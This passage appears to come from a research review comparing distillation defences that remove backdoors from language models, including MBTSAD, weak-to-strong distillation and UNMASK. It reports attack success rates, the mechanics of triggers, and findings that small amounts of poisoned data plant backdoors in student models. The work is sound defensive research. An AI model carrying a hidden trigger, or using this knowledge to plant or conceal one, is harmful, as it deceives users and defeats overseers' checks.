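The closest descendant of NAD for text is MBTSAD, which Ding, Niu and Yi (2025), in *MBTSAD*, tested on BERT, an older language model that they had fine-tuned to judge reviews. BERT is a transformer, and each of its layers has several attention heads. Every head produces a table of weights that records how much each word draws on every other word. Ding and colleagues square these weights and add them up over the heads:

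$$AE(a^n) = \sum_{j=1}^{c} |a^{n,j}|^2$$

Here $a^{n,j}$ is the table of attention weights for head $j$ in layer $n$, and $c$ is the number of heads. The rest of the attention loss is the same as in NAD, with each summed table divided by its length. But these weights have one number per pair of words and show where information comes from, whereas NAD's maps show how strongly the network responds. Ding and colleagues also distil the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on, which is close to the raw-activation matching that failed in the original NAD experiments.

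The teacher is the backdoored model fine-tuned on altered sentences with the correct labels, instead of on ordinary text. Some words in these sentences are split in two at random places, so that "funny" might become "fu nny". The student is the original backdoored model. Fine-tuning the teacher and distilling it into the student both use 20% of the clean training data.

The table shows attack success rates averaged over three attacks and two collections of reviews.

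| Repair | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 93.9% |
| Clean fine-tuning | 86.3% |
| The teacher alone | 34.5% |
| MBTSAD | 13.6% |
| MBTSAD without the attention term | 24.1% |
| MBTSAD without the hidden-state term | 30.1% |
| Classification loss only | 45.0% |

The student kept less of the backdoor than its teacher did, as in the NAD paper, and clean accuracy fell by less than one point. Removing the attention term from the loss weakens the defence, but removing the hidden-state term weakens it more. The evidence covers one small model with word-level triggers, and Ding and colleagues set the loss weights separately for each attack, which a real defender couldn't do.

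NAD did much worse in an image-text model. *Once Poisoned, Arbitrarily Controlled* applied it to the image encoder only, and attack success fell from 92.00% to 89.33%, while the score on clean questions fell by 3.28 points. This is one test in a paper that proposes an attack, so it is weak evidence of how well a carefully tuned version would do. Distillation did better on pre-trained image encoders with the BadEncoder backdoor. *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?* (2024) found that a fine-tuned teacher was the best of four kinds, but attack success still averaged 21.60%.

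Work on larger language models has mostly stopped using attention as the signal. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning Backdoor Attacks for LLMs with Weak-to-Strong Knowledge Distillation*, use a small clean BERT as the teacher for backdoored versions of Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen2.5. Training updates only a small set of added weights, so that the student matches the teacher's output probabilities and final hidden states. The defender must be able to get a clean small model, which NAD does not require.

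Nearly all the benefit came from the hidden states. For a backdoored Llama 3, training on the correct labels alone left the attack working 99.89% of the time. Adding the output probabilities lowered this to 84.27%, while adding the hidden states instead lowered it to 5.39%. On a summarization task with Qwen2.5, the full method reduced attack success from 95.62% to 0.19%.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents UNMASK, which combines distillation with a recovered trigger and is designed for models that write by filling in blanks in parallel. UNMASK searches for the trigger using a suspicious prompt, not the model alone. It blanks out each word of the prompt in turn, then measures how much the predicted answer changes and how poorly the rest of the prompt explains the word. A word that scores high on both is the suspected trigger.

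The defender then freezes a copy of the backdoored model as the teacher and trains the student with this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_j(x^c; \theta^T) \,\|\, p_j(x^\tau; \theta^S)\big) + \beta \sum_{j} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_j(x^c; \theta^T) \,\|\, p_j(x^c; \theta^S)\big)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $p_j$ is the prediction for the answer's $j$-th token. The teacher, with weights $\theta^T$, receives the clean prompt $x^c$. The student, with weights $\theta^S$, receives the same prompt both with the trigger ($x^\tau$) and without it. The student learns to answer a triggered prompt as the teacher answers a clean one. The teacher can keep its backdoor because it never receives the trigger.

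With 512 unlabelled prompts, this method reduced average attack success from 95% to 1% on free-form answers, and a separate language model rated the quality of clean answers as almost unchanged. The method distils the model's outputs and can be applied only after the defender has received a triggered prompt.

A backdoored teacher is more dangerous if the training prompts contain the trigger. *Inherited or Learned?* (Sumit, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) distilled backdoored language models using prompts of which 5% were triggered, and the students acquired backdoors. Much of the backdoor came from the data. Llama and Gemma students learned it from 150 poisoned examples without any teacher when the trigger was at the end of the instruction. NAD and MBTSAD train only on clean data, so their students cannot learn the backdoor from poisoned examples.

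### Whether a fixed trigger is easier in text

Zhao and colleagues used three triggers that range from fixed to variable: the characters "mn", the sentence "I watched this 3D movie", and a sentence structure whose words differ in every input. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly removed the structural backdoor on two of their three datasets, so only the third dataset, a collection of news articles, allows a comparison. The table averages attack success over the three language models.

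| Trigger | After ordinary fine-tuning | After distillation from a clean teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Rare characters | 93.4% | 7.7% |
| Fixed sentence | 93.9% | 16.6% |
| Sentence structure | 89.2% | 33.6% |

All three backdoors were about equally strong before the repair, and the more the trigger's wording varied, the more of the backdoor survived.

Inversion shows a similar pattern, though the evidence is weaker. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by an obsessive interest in Harry Potter, however it is worded. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have activated it. The test used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so it may understate how much such a model leaks. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes a search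 for triggers defined by meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. The search worked on toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Fixed wording therefore seems to make a text backdoor easier to find and remove. Trigger length matters much less if the search is good, since recovery rates were 98% for one-token triggers and 92% for three-token triggers. Attention distillation remains untested on this point, because all of MBTSAD's attacks used word-level triggers.
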